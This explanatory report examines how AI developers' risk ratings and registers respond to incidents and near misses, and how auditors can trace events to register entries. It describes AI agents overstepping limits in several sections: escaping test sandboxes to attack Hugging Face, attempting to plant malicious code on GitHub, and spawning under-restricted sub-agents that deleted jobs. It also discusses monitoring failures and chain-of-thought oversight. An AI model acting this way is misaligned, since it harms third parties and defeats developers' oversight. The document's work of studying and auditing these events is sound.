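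The May change to the novel weapons threshold is harder to judge. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" capable attackers, and now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts those attackers would otherwise need. The new wording seems to set a higher bar. But another part of the definition has become broader. In February, Anthropic described the threat as weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19, while the policy now includes weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

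Two weeks after the change, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold. Its system card for the model also states that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This is close to the old test, so the model might have crossed the threshold under the wording that applied until 26 May. Anthropic's stated reason for the change is plausible, because helping with part of a weapons project is less dangerous than replacing the experts whose scarcity holds it back. But the timing makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic changed the threshold to improve it or to accommodate the model.

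Mowshowitz finds the new AI research wording harder to follow but acceptable. He is more worried about the weapons threshold, because it now covers only one route to a novel weapon, replacing scarce experts. He also expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, a leading developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the result. He accepts that developers may relax a rule when they have good evidence, but wants a much higher bar for this, especially when a decision is pending. A developer could answer much of this criticism by rating each new model under both the old and the new wording for a few months after a change.

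### Adding new risks to a framework

A finding may also reveal a risk that the framework does not cover, which would require a new entry. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a capability level for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. It covers models that people could misuse to substantially change others' beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The company also expanded its approach to misaligned models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. The framework now requires a safety case, a detailed argument that the risk is manageable, for large internal deployments of models with advanced AI research abilities. In April 2026 the company added lower "tracked" levels in some domains to detect less extreme risks sooner.

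Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, attribute the changes to research, expert advice and lessons from using earlier versions. They mention the company's own research on how generative AI manipulates people, but do not cite a particular test result or incident as the cause of either addition. A finding may have prompted one of the additions, but unless the company names it, outsiders cannot trace the new category to its evidence or calculate the lag between the two.

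OpenAI's framework fully tracks a capability only if the possible harm meets five criteria, one of which is that OpenAI can measure it. The Decoder reports that less understood risks, such as autonomous replication and deliberate underperformance on tests, go into separate research categories while OpenAI develops ways to assess them. OpenAI can therefore list a new concern before a reliable test for it exists, but the High and Critical ratings do not yet apply to it.

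Most frameworks are weak at finding new risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study by SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers recorded their reasoning and any supporting quotations for each score. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

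Most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. Their frameworks focused on risk categories chosen in advance and did not define a process for detecting others. The study also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. When a company did not publish a changelog explaining its reasons, outsiders could not easily tell whether a change was a sensible adaptation or a lowering of standards.

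The scores measure companies' written commitments, and SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that practice may differ and that scoring involves judgement. A company could have a good process for finding new risks but leave it out of its framework. The study also predates Anthropic's rewritten policy and Google DeepMind's tracked levels. Still, if a company scores near zero, outsiders have no published commitment to hold it to when a test reveals a danger outside its existing categories.

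## Whether incidents and near misses changed developers' published risk ratings

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its published risk rating for misaligned models because of disclosures that AI models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. It also retroactively raised one of the ratings it had published in February, because it had found that its filters against biological weapons had not run on part of its traffic for 11 months.

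Anthropic's February and August reports cover much the same risks, so readers can compare them entry by entry. The August ratings below come from accounts by Axios, ai.rud.is and Mowshowitz.

| Risk | February 2026 | August 2026 | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, renamed misalignment in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible | Low | Incidents in cybersecurity tests |
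| Automated research and development | Very low | Low, with less confidence | Saturated tests |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible; revised in August to low | Low but not negligible | Missing filters |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty | No change |
| Offensive cyber capability | No rating | No rating | – |

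The entries do not match exactly. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a 2026 commentary on the August report, counts three threat models because Anthropic had grouped the two kinds of weapons together. Anthropic also redefined the sabotage entry when renaming it, which affects which events count.

### How the misalignment rating rose

The rating predates the two reports. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk from models deployed by summer 2025 to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic used almost the same words in February. In April, it called the risk from Claude Mythos Preview very low but higher than for previous models, and said it would have to speed up its work on mitigations to keep risks low. The assessed risk had therefore already risen once while the label stayed at "very low".

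In its June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that its assessment "remains" that alignment risk is low, although it did not raise the rating to low until two months later. Anthropic was probably using "low" loosely, as it had in its February report. Its September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 is clearer, giving the rating as low "rather than very low".

Anthropic attributes the August change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. It also says its own arguments probably still support a "very low" rating. The Next Web concludes that Anthropic was responding to uncertainty and had no new evidence.

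But the incidents were new evidence about whether Anthropic's arguments could be trusted. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 if a company's safety argument is sound, and 1 in 1,000 if the argument has a serious flaw. If the company thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of such a flaw, its overall estimate is

0.99 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁵

If an incident raises the chance of a flaw to 10 per cent, the estimate becomes

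0.90 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.10 × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴

The risk is now more than five times as high, although every step of the argument is unchanged. These figures are invented, but they show how Anthropic could reasonably raise the rating while still believing that its argument was probably right.

The incidents cast doubt on the part of the argument that depends on Anthropic's ability to notice misbehaviour. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic relied on its monitoring to reveal serious misalignment, yet had not noticed its own test incidents until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of US Rep. Casar (2026) similarly says that nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

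The rating does not show which part of the estimate changed. In Mowshowitz's account, the August report divides misalignment into three kinds: misalignment that Anthropic knows about, unknown misalignment that appears in a broad range of situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. The risk from each kind is

probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that controls fail to prevent

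The test incidents could affect any of these factors. Recklessness is a known form of misalignment, so an attack on a real company might raise the expected harm from recklessness. Going months without detection suggests that controls would prevent less of that harm than previously thought. A risk register should record which factor the owner changed, because safer training would reduce the harm from recklessness, while better monitoring would improve detection.

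Mowshowitz also thinks the arguments never supported "very low". Anthropic separately rates the risk from engineered misalignment, which somebody has deliberately put into a model, as low, and a total that includes a low risk cannot be very low. Anthropic could reply that the "very low" rating covers only misalignment that arises naturally, but a reader who sees only the label would not know that. Mowshowitz leans towards "medium", though he notes that the labels don't seem to be strictly defined. Without strict definitions, outsiders cannot work out how serious another incident would have to be to raise the rating again.

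Anthropic's decision to raise the rating appears to have followed a real debate about the evidence. The company gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to review a draft of the report. According to the review, as quoted by The Next Web, the decision "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people arguing on both sides. The review took 24 minutes and came from a Claude model assessing the risk of Claude models, so it is no substitute for an outside audit, but Anthropic published it and called its criticisms fair.

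### The UK institute's tests

The report's coverage date was 15 July, but the disclosures that Anthropic cites came later. Anthropic found its first three incidents on 24 July. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found another incident in its own tests on 28 July.

AISI deliberately gave models internet access while testing what they could do without their usual filters. According to ai.rud.is, it ran one challenge 122 times between 25 and 28 July, using several models. In ten of those runs, about 8 per cent, a model acted against real targets on the internet without being told to. These runs included 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The totals alone do not show which model was more dangerous, since that depends on how many runs each had.

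In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a code-sharing site. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They declared a security incident and stopped all related evaluations. The tests had begun at most three days earlier, compared with about three months for the earliest of the incidents that Anthropic found in July.

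AISI points out that these conditions do not reflect how the public uses the models, so the results are weak evidence of how often a model would do this in ordinary use. They are better evidence of what a model might do if its filters failed.

ai.rud.is treats the AISI tests as the main reason for the higher rating. Anthropic's own explanation is broader, because it refers to incident disclosures in cybersecurity evaluations without singling one out. Its own incidents, and perhaps OpenAI's, could have contributed too. That makes "recent incident disclosures" too vague a reason to show which assumption failed.

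Anthropic published the new rating 21 days after finding its own incidents and 17 days after AISI found the one on GitHub. These are upper limits on the time Anthropic took to change its assessment, because it could have decided before publication. If it had kept strictly to the coverage date, it might not have published the change until the next risk report, which could come as late as February 2027, though a system card might have included it sooner.

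Anthropic had not yet reviewed AISI's transcripts when the August report came out. Raising the rating first was sensible, because the company could lower it if the transcripts proved less worrying than they sounded. After reading them, it would need to record its findings so that others could tell whether the August rating was still provisional.

### Events with no stated effect on the rating

The August report describes other failures that Anthropic did not give as reasons for the higher rating. One resembles the sample register entry in which an agent deletes customer data. An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with access to very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with fewer restrictions than they should have had, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. The deletions alerted staff to the problem. Anthropic believes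 the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from running with so few restrictions. The event may fall outside the misalignment entry. In February, Anthropic's description of sabotage included harm from "more innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations. According to Mowshowitz, the August version excludes honest mistakes. If the agent made an error, its deletions would have fit the February entry but not the August one. Anthropic may have wanted a clearer definition of misalignment, but it would then need another entry for serious accidents that result from a model's honest mistakes.

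Other failures affected the evidence behind the rating. Anthropic is not supposed to reward or penalise a model's chain of thought during training, because the model could learn to write reasoning that looks good but reveals less. Anthropic found that the chain of thought had repeatedly reached the reward calculation by accident. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's estimates that this affected 0.2 per cent of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.1 per cent for Mythos Preview, and 2.7 per cent for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic believes that this substantially damaged its ability to monitor Mythos Preview through the model's reasoning.

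This is a near miss for the register even if it harmed nobody. The August rating depends partly on the claim that models have little ability to plan harmful actions without revealing them, and much of the evidence for that claim comes from reading the models' reasoning. Anthropic disclosed the problem, so readers can see the connection, but it did not say how far the problem lowered confidence in the rating.

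Anthropic redacted one further incident in full. The review by Mythos 5 called it among the most informative about model alignment and argued that Anthropic could have published an abstract version. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the redaction, but outsiders cannot tell whether the incident raised the rating, lowered Anthropic's confidence in it or had no effect.

### The missing filters

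AI companies pay people to talk to their models and rate the answers, then use those ratings in training. Anthropic does this through human feedback platforms. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic through these platforms.

About 50,000 workers had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted the workers, but Anthropic now says many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less capable kind of attacker that its filters are meant to stop. The gap began in May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these filters. That month, it also committed to monitoring whether its published account of the filters was still accurate.

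A setting intended only for internal use had turned off both the filters' blocking and the record of what they would have flagged. Staff who reviewed flagged conversations saw nothing unusual because no flags reached them.

Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the human side of the conversations for harmful biological content. The Next Web gives the results:

| Group | Transcripts flagged as high risk | What staff read |
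|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | – |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | A random 30 |
| Everything else | 62 | All 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | 92 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the transcripts they read, although they identified a handful of conversations that could have had harmless or harmful uses. The random sample could have missed concerning transcripts. If 34 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had been concerning, a random sample of 30 would have included none of them about one time in 20.

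A larger uncertainty is how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 failed to flag. Anthropic could estimate this by mixing known harmful conversations into the data and counting how many it flags, much like the reviewer drill in the sample entry.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It argues that building a biological weapon would require sustained help over weeks. Mowshowitz disagrees, because someone missing only one piece of knowledge might get it from a single conversation. The length of each conversation is also weak evidence of how often a person came back. The 50,000 people averaged about 2,660 exchanges each, so some of them must have used the models a great deal.

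On the available evidence, this was a near miss, because there is no known misuse. Luck may have prevented harm, since a capable person with bad intentions could have exploited the missing filters.

Anthropic learned of a related incident from an outside tip in April 2026. A few contractors at data-labelling companies had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. They had access to that model for about two weeks, again without the biological filters. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. It says nobody reached customer data or took the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

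### How the gap changed February's rating

Anthropic's February report did not cover this route. The Next Web quotes the company as admitting that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The omission is surprising because Anthropic described the report as an assessment of its activities as a whole, including models it used only internally. But such omissions may be common, since Ziosi and colleagues write that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

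The February report listed real-time filters among Anthropic's protections against known chemical and biological weapons, along with manual vetting of users exempt from those filters. The assumption that Anthropic had vetted these users turned out to be false, as about 50,000 people were exempt without its vetting. If a risk register had stated this assumption, someone could easily have checked it by listing every group whose traffic bypassed the filters and finding out who had approved each one.

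Anthropic now rates the risk its models posed in February as low, where the original report had said "very low but not negligible". The new rating corrects the earlier one and does not mean that the risk has grown. In February, the entry was wrong but probably not stale, because it could become stale only once Anthropic knew about the gap, and the company does not appear to have known then.

The gap closed in April, so Anthropic presumably knew about it by then. It published the corrected rating on 14 August, at least three and a half months later, compared with 17 or 21 days for the misalignment rating. Anthropic may have changed its internal assessment much earlier and spent the remaining time reviewing transcripts, which would have helped it decide how far to change the rating, but outsiders can see only the publication date.

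Publishing the correction was good practice. If Anthropic had replaced the old rating without comment, readers could not have told whether the danger was new or the earlier rating had been wrong. A risk register should likewise keep the original score, the corrected score and the date the owner learned of the error.

The rating for novel weapons stayed the same, plausibly because it did not depend on filters. In February, Anthropic based that rating on its judgement that Claude Opus 4.6 could not give enough help, and listed continuing capability tests as the safeguard. It mentioned filters only as a possible future protection. The filter failure therefore directly contradicted Anthropic's reasoning for known weapons, but not its reasoning for novel ones.

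The gap should still affect other entries. Anthropic says the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about. That applies to any rating that depends on a control nobody has recently checked, whatever harm the control is meant to prevent.

No independent check of this evidence appears to be public either. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, notes that Anthropic had not disclosed any independent evaluation of the non-public evidence on chemical and biological risks. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a formal role in Anthropic's governance, can require an external review of a risk report, but it had not required one for the August report.

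### Cyberattacks without a cyber rating

The incidents that raised the misalignment rating were cyberattacks, but Anthropic does not rate the risk from its models' offensive cyber capability. According to ai.rud.is, the August report has no chapter on this capability, and Anthropic's policy sets no threshold for it.

Cyber capability nevertheless affected many of Anthropic's decisions. The company held Mythos 5 back from general release and added filters to the public version, Fable 5. It is also moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect long-running cyber campaigns. Anthropic publishes test results in its system cards but gives no overall judgement of how much cyber risk remains after these controls.

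In February, Anthropic said it was concentrating on a few catastrophic risks, meaning the most severe harms, such as existential threats or a fundamental destabilisation of global systems. It said it also cared about other risks. Where laws define catastrophic risk differently, it promised to meet their requirements in separate documents, which could include an assessment of cyber risk. A short list is also practical, because the August report already runs to 186 pages.

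Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyberattacks may not be catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks Anthropic needs to deal with them in practice. Other developers' frameworks support his view. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, reports that most frontier frameworks describe systematic processes for identifying extreme cyber risks. OpenAI, for example, gives cyber capability its own rating.

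Anthropic's misalignment entry covers part of the risk. In February, the company included the possibility of a model inserting and exploiting security vulnerabilities without permission. The entry would not cover a criminal who persuades a model to attack a hospital, because the model would be doing what its user wanted. Such an attack could lead Anthropic to change its filters and access rules without changing any of the report's ratings.

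A single misalignment rating can also fall while cyber risk rises. Suppose a model attacks an outside system in one run in 100,000, and one attack in ten succeeds. Its successor makes half as many attempts, but four in ten succeed. The successor looks better behaved, but successful attacks double from one to two per million runs. Separate entries for the attempt rate and the success rate would reveal the change.

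### OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face. They had used a previously unknown vulnerability to leave their restricted environment and reach a system with internet access, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026). METR investigated the attack independently and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined it. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked.

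The attack was evidence of both what the agents could do and what they would do without permission. The High and Critical levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework measure capability, so evidence of what the agents could do clearly fits there. Evidence of what they would do without permission is harder to place, though an agent's willingness to leave a test could matter a great deal even if its hacking skills were only average.

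OpenAI's immediate response was to pause some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported on 18 August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that its largest planned training run remained on hold until 28 August. A pause limits potential harm while it lasts, but OpenAI could resume the work without changing its risk ratings.

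OpenAI also described changes to its controls. In an account of cyber tests by outside organisations, OpenAI reports that Irregular, which also built the exercises in Anthropic's incidents, had left a connection open that let OpenAI's models reach the internet. OpenAI says that these events and the Hugging Face attack both point to the need to improve the security and safety systems around models as capabilities advance. That statement is about controls, and in it OpenAI does not say whether it now considers its models more likely to act without permission.

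OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cyber capability on 1 September, 50 days after the attack ended. It attributed the rating to the new model's capabilities, so the timing alone is not evidence that the attack caused the change. The attack could have contributed, since breaking into a real company is a demanding test of skill, but readers could trace that connection only if OpenAI stated it.

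The headline of the Axios report suggests that OpenAI also planned to revise its rules. The effect on a risk register would depend on the revision. Requiring stricter isolation for tests would change a control, while creating a rated category for models that take unauthorised actions would add an entry. Changing the point at which such behaviour stops a release would alter the consequences of an entry but not the entry itself. The public could trace a change in the framework to the incident only if OpenAI named the attack as a reason and identified the category or level it changed.

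The law may not have required OpenAI to report the attack as a critical safety incident. LawAI, an organisation that studies the law of AI, concludes that only the category for models that deceive their developer could apply, and that the attack may meet only some of its conditions. OpenAI's public disclosure therefore went beyond what the incident rules clearly required, and it allowed other developers to learn from an attack they might never have heard about through official reports.

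### Meta, Google and xAI

Meta also had a test incident in the same period. ComplexDiscovery lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI among the developers whose models went beyond what their cybersecurity tests allowed. In Meta's case, as in Anthropic's, a misconfiguration gave the model access to the live internet. Moonshot's test environment had an overly permissive list of allowed connections.

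These are again failures of controls, and a company could fix them without changing a risk rating. To show that the incident changed Meta's assessment, an outsider would need comparable ratings from before and after it, or a statement from Meta linking the incident to the assessment. Anthropic's regular risk reports allow this kind of comparison. In its response to Anthropic's new policy early in the year, GovAI hoped that other companies would also adopt such reports.

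Google DeepMind added to its framework in September 2025 and April 2026, before the July incidents, so it cannot have been responding to them. Neither Google nor xAI is among the four developers in ComplexDiscovery's account, but the incidents are still relevant to both. Both companies build similar models, and the events on rivals' systems could contradict assumptions in their own registers, such as the assumption that a model will stop when it recognises a real target.

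It is unclear who at xAI would make that comparison. Mowshowitz recalls that Elon Musk, who runs the company, said it had no safety department because everyone there was responsible for safety. If that is still true, many people at xAI might hear about an incident at another company without anyone having the specific job of reopening a risk entry.

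## How an auditor traces an event to a register entry

An auditor who can see the register and the records behind it can find out whether xAI, or any other developer, reopened an entry after hearing about a rival's incident, which published ratings cannot show. The auditor starts with an event and looks for the decision it led to.

In an invented example, a reviewer refused a deletion request on 14 May 2026. The auditor finds the refusal in the reviewer's log, where the safety team has numbered it NM-31. The register's version history shows that on 9 June the entry's owner raised the residual score from 8 to 12, citing NM-31 and a new drill. The minutes of a risk meeting that day confirm that the drill's results were the reason for the increase. The event-to-entry lag was 26 days.

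### Testing in both directions

Starting from events reveals evidence that the developer ignored. An auditor who started from the register would miss any event that nobody had connected to an entry.

Starting from changed register entries lets an auditor find scores that changed without evidence. Suppose an owner lowered a score from 12 to 8 two weeks before a launch and wrote "controls improved", but the developer has no record of a new control, test or drill. An auditor who started from events would miss this change because there was no event to trace.

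Financial auditors also work in both directions, tracing invoices to the ledger to check whether it is complete and ledger entries back to invoices to check whether the entries are genuine.

A developer usually changes far fewer register entries in a year than it has events, so an auditor may be able to check every change. Suppose the developer changed 25 scores. It cited an event or evaluation finding for 18, evidence from a scheduled review for four, and nothing for the other three. The auditor should first check whether those three scores went up or down. An unexplained decrease is usually more worrying, because it may allow the developer to drop a control.

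Outsiders can do a rough version of this backward test with public documents. For example, ai.rud.is connected the August change in Anthropic's rating for known chemical and biological weapons to the 11-month gap in the company's filters, but the higher misalignment rating can't be traced to a single event. The forward test works less well with public documents, because a developer can describe an event without saying what it decided about a rating, as Anthropic did with the deleted computing jobs.

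### Where the list of events should come from

The auditor needs a list of events for the forward test, and it should not come only from the register's owner. The owner cannot list a near miss they never heard about and has little reason to list one they dismissed, so events missing from their list are likely to be missing from the register too.

Even an honest search can miss events. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found its fourth test incident only by assembling transcripts for METR. Preparing for an outside review thus added an incident to the list before the review began.

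A developer may also know about an event and not announce it. Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* mentions that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and many other sites, and that OpenAI chose not to disclose this until Reuters made it public. OpenAI may well have recorded the event internally, but an auditor who relied on its announcements would have missed it.

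The risk management framework from NIST, the US standards institute, also supports a wide search. According to the text Barrett and colleagues reproduce, evidence for a risk's likelihood and magnitude includes public incident reports and feedback from people outside the team that built or deployed the system.

| Source | Events it may contain | Events it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| System cards | Escape attempts and other bad behaviour in tests before release | Events after release |
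| Outside testers' reports | Behaviour that the developer's own tests did not provoke | Events inside the developer's own operations |
| Security tickets | Unusual traffic, leaked keys, misconfigured test environments | Harmful behaviour that breaks no security rule |
| Press reports, complaints and incident databases | Events that affected outsiders | Near misses |
| A fresh search of transcripts | Events that nobody reported | Events unlike those the search was designed to find |

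The auditor should decide what counts as a qualifying event before learning which events have entries. Otherwise, the developer can argue that any event without an entry never qualified.

An auditor can use the overlap between two lists of events to estimate how many events are on neither. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. Suppose the owner's list has 480 events and the auditor finds 300 in independent sources, with 240 appearing in both. The owner listed 240 of the auditor's 300 events, or 80 per cent. If the owner also listed 80 per cent of all events, the total is 480/0.8 = 600. The combined list has 480 + 300 − 240 = 540 events, so about 60 are missing from both.

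This calculation assumes that being on one list does not make an event more likely to be on the other. In practice, both lists are likely to include dramatic events and omit quiet near misses, so more than 60 events are probably missing.

### Which records count as evidence

Five kinds of record can connect an event to an entry. The table puts the strongest first.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
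|---|---|---|
| Dated version history | Who changed the entry, how and when | May not give the reason |
| Event number inside the entry | Which event the owner considered | Someone can add it later |
| Meeting records | Who discussed the event and why they decided as they did | Often brief, and sometimes written afterwards |
| Changed controls | That the developer acted | A team can change a control without reviewing the risk |
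| Interviews | What people remember and how the process works in practice | Memory and self-interest |

An auditor checks version history first because software records it at the time of the change and the entry's owner normally cannot alter it. A "last updated" column is much weaker evidence because anyone can type a date into it.

Auditors should compare the versions of a document directly instead of relying on a summary of the changes. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, its fourth safety level, by the time its models reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had dropped this promise without explicitly mentioning it on its version history page. A marked-up PDF linked from the page did discuss the change, so Anthropic had not hidden it, but someone who read only the page would have missed it.

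Event numbers would also make public risk reports easier to follow. Anthropic's August report divides its case on misalignment into eight numbered claims. Claim 5, for example, is that controls would probably mitigate catastrophic harm from certain kinds of misalignment. If Anthropic listed the incidents relevant to each claim, readers could see which claims each incident had weakened.

Changed controls show that a developer took an event seriously, but not that it reconsidered the risk. Anthropic described several security improvements a month after disclosing its test incidents. An engineer can make such improvements without opening the register, so the entry for that risk may still describe the old control.

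Interviews rank last as evidence because people forget and may want to protect themselves or their colleagues. For example, the only explanation for keeping the helicopter route near Reagan airport came from one person's memory of what others had said. But interviews help auditors learn what to look for, since an engineer may mention a near miss that isn't in any database. Auditors should therefore hold them early and then look for records that confirm what people said.

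The date of a document matters as much as its type. For an earlier review of an Anthropic report, METR received a draft of the company's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. The draft is better evidence of what Anthropic thought beforehand, because the company wrote the answers knowing a reviewer would read them.

### Links added just before an audit

Staff who know an auditor is coming have a reason to tidy the register. Some of this tidying is harmless, but it can make a neglected event look as though someone had considered it promptly.

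The clearest sign that a developer updated its register for the audit is a cluster in the dates when it linked events to entries. If a developer adds 41 links evenly over a year, about 1.6 will fall in each fortnight. If 30 of the 41 date from the fortnight after the auditor announced the visit, somebody probably went through the register to prepare for it.

An owner who links an event late also tends to add only its number, leaving the score, assumptions and controls unchanged without giving a reason. The same sentence may appear under several unrelated events. Sometimes the dates are impossible, as when a decision dated 20 May cites a drill held in June.

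There can be innocent explanations: a move to new software may have given every link the same date, or the team may have been clearing a backlog that it had openly reported. The auditor can settle many of these cases by asking for a backup of the register from before the announcement. Links in the backup count as decisions made before it. Links added later still have some value because someone has now considered the event, but the auditor should measure the lag to the day they were actually added.

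### Judging a decision to change nothing

The auditor should judge a "no change" decision by what the team knew on the day. If the team left the database entry unchanged on 20 May because it already included a forecast of one out-of-scope attempt a quarter, the auditor should check that the forecast was in the register before the near miss. It would be unfair to fault the decision because of something that happened in July.

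A good reason refers to something that could have turned out differently, such as the number of attempts that quarter. "No harm occurred" is a poor reason because it applies to every near miss.

Auditors should also read all the "no change" decisions on an entry together. Suppose the forecast is one out-of-scope request a quarter, the agent makes five in one quarter, and the owner closes each with the note that a single request is consistent with the forecast. Each note is correct by itself, but if the forecast were right, five or more requests would occur in only about 0.4 per cent of quarters. The owner should have raised the forecast by the fifth request.

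The auditor should also consider the decision-maker's position. If the manager responsible for a launch closed every event that might have delayed it, the auditor should ask someone without a stake in the launch to reconsider a few of them.

An auditor can agree with a score and still doubt a related decision. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with the August report that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A single verdict on the entry would have to leave out one of these conclusions.

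### How many events to check

If a developer has hundreds of events, the auditor can check a random sample. Suppose a fraction p of events are untraced, which means that the auditor can find no recorded disposition for them. The chance that a sampled event is traced is 1 − p, and the chance that all n sampled events are traced is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent sure of finding at least one untraced event, the auditor needs this to be no more than 0.05, which gives

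n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up to a whole number.

| Share of events untraced | Sample needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

If all 59 events in a sample are traced, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 5 per cent of events on the list are untraced, but cannot conclude that every event is traced.

The formula assumes a long list. If the list has only 100 events and five are untraced, checking 45 is enough, because each traced event the auditor checks raises the share of untraced events among those left. A developer with three qualifying events a month has only 36 a year, so its auditor should check them all.

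### A worked audit

Suppose the auditor draws 59 events at random from the combined list of 540.

| Result | Events | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a changed entry | 41 | 69% |
| "No change" with a recorded reason | 11 | 19% |
| Untraced | 7 | 12% |

The best estimate is that 11.9 per cent (7/59) of events on the list are untraced. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95 per cent interval runs from 4.9 to 22.9 per cent. Seven or more untraced events would turn up only 2.5 per cent of the time if the true rate were at the lower limit, as would seven or fewer if it were at the upper limit. Across the whole list, that means about 64 untraced events, though there could be between 26 and 124.

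The interval is wide because the auditor chose a sample large enough to detect a problem, not to measure it closely. Halving the width would take roughly four times as many events. An auditor could defend a finding like this one:

The auditors drew 59 events at random from a list of 540, which they compiled from the developer's log and independent sources. Forty-one events had led to a changed register entry, and 11 had a recorded reason for no change. The auditors found no recorded decision on the other seven, or 12 per cent (95 per cent interval: 5 to 23 per cent). They estimate that at least 60 events are missing from the list. They did not assess whether each score is correct.

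If the true rate of untraced events were 5 per cent, a sample of 59 would contain seven or more of them less than 3 per cent of the time. The developer would therefore have a weak defence if it replied that it tolerates 5 per cent and that the interval just includes that figure.

The auditor could not claim that the register is 88 per cent complete. If none of the 60 missing events has a disposition either, the share without one rises to (64 + 60)/600, or about 21 per cent. If the auditor also rejects three of the 11 reasons for "no change" as empty phrases, ten of the 59 events lack an adequate decision, or 17 per cent, with an interval of 8 to 29 per cent.

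A random sample is a poor way to check the most serious events, because each event has only an 11 per cent chance of being among the 59 selected. The auditor should therefore also check every event that could have caused severe harm, and report those results separately, because adding them to the random sample would distort the estimate.

### What outside reviewers can see and publish

These tests require a good deal of access, and published reviews of AI developers have mostly assessed the arguments in risk reports. Jurkovic and colleagues used only the internal version of Anthropic's risk report when they reviewed its misalignment chapter, and METR published their review on 20 October 2026. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions while the company reviewed the text.

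A company's veto makes published reviews harder to interpret even if the company never uses it, because readers wouldn't see any reviews it blocked. If five of ten reviews were critical and companies blocked three of those, readers would see seven reviews, only two of them critical.

Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced broader terms for future work, including "employee-like access" for a METR team. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. The last column below is a judgement about which tests each arrangement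 would permit.

| Arrangement | Access | Control over publication | Tracing it would permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of 20 October | The internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact | Neither direction |
| First tier, including the biosecurity group SecureBio | Narrow investigations | Evaluator needs approval | Perhaps a single entry |
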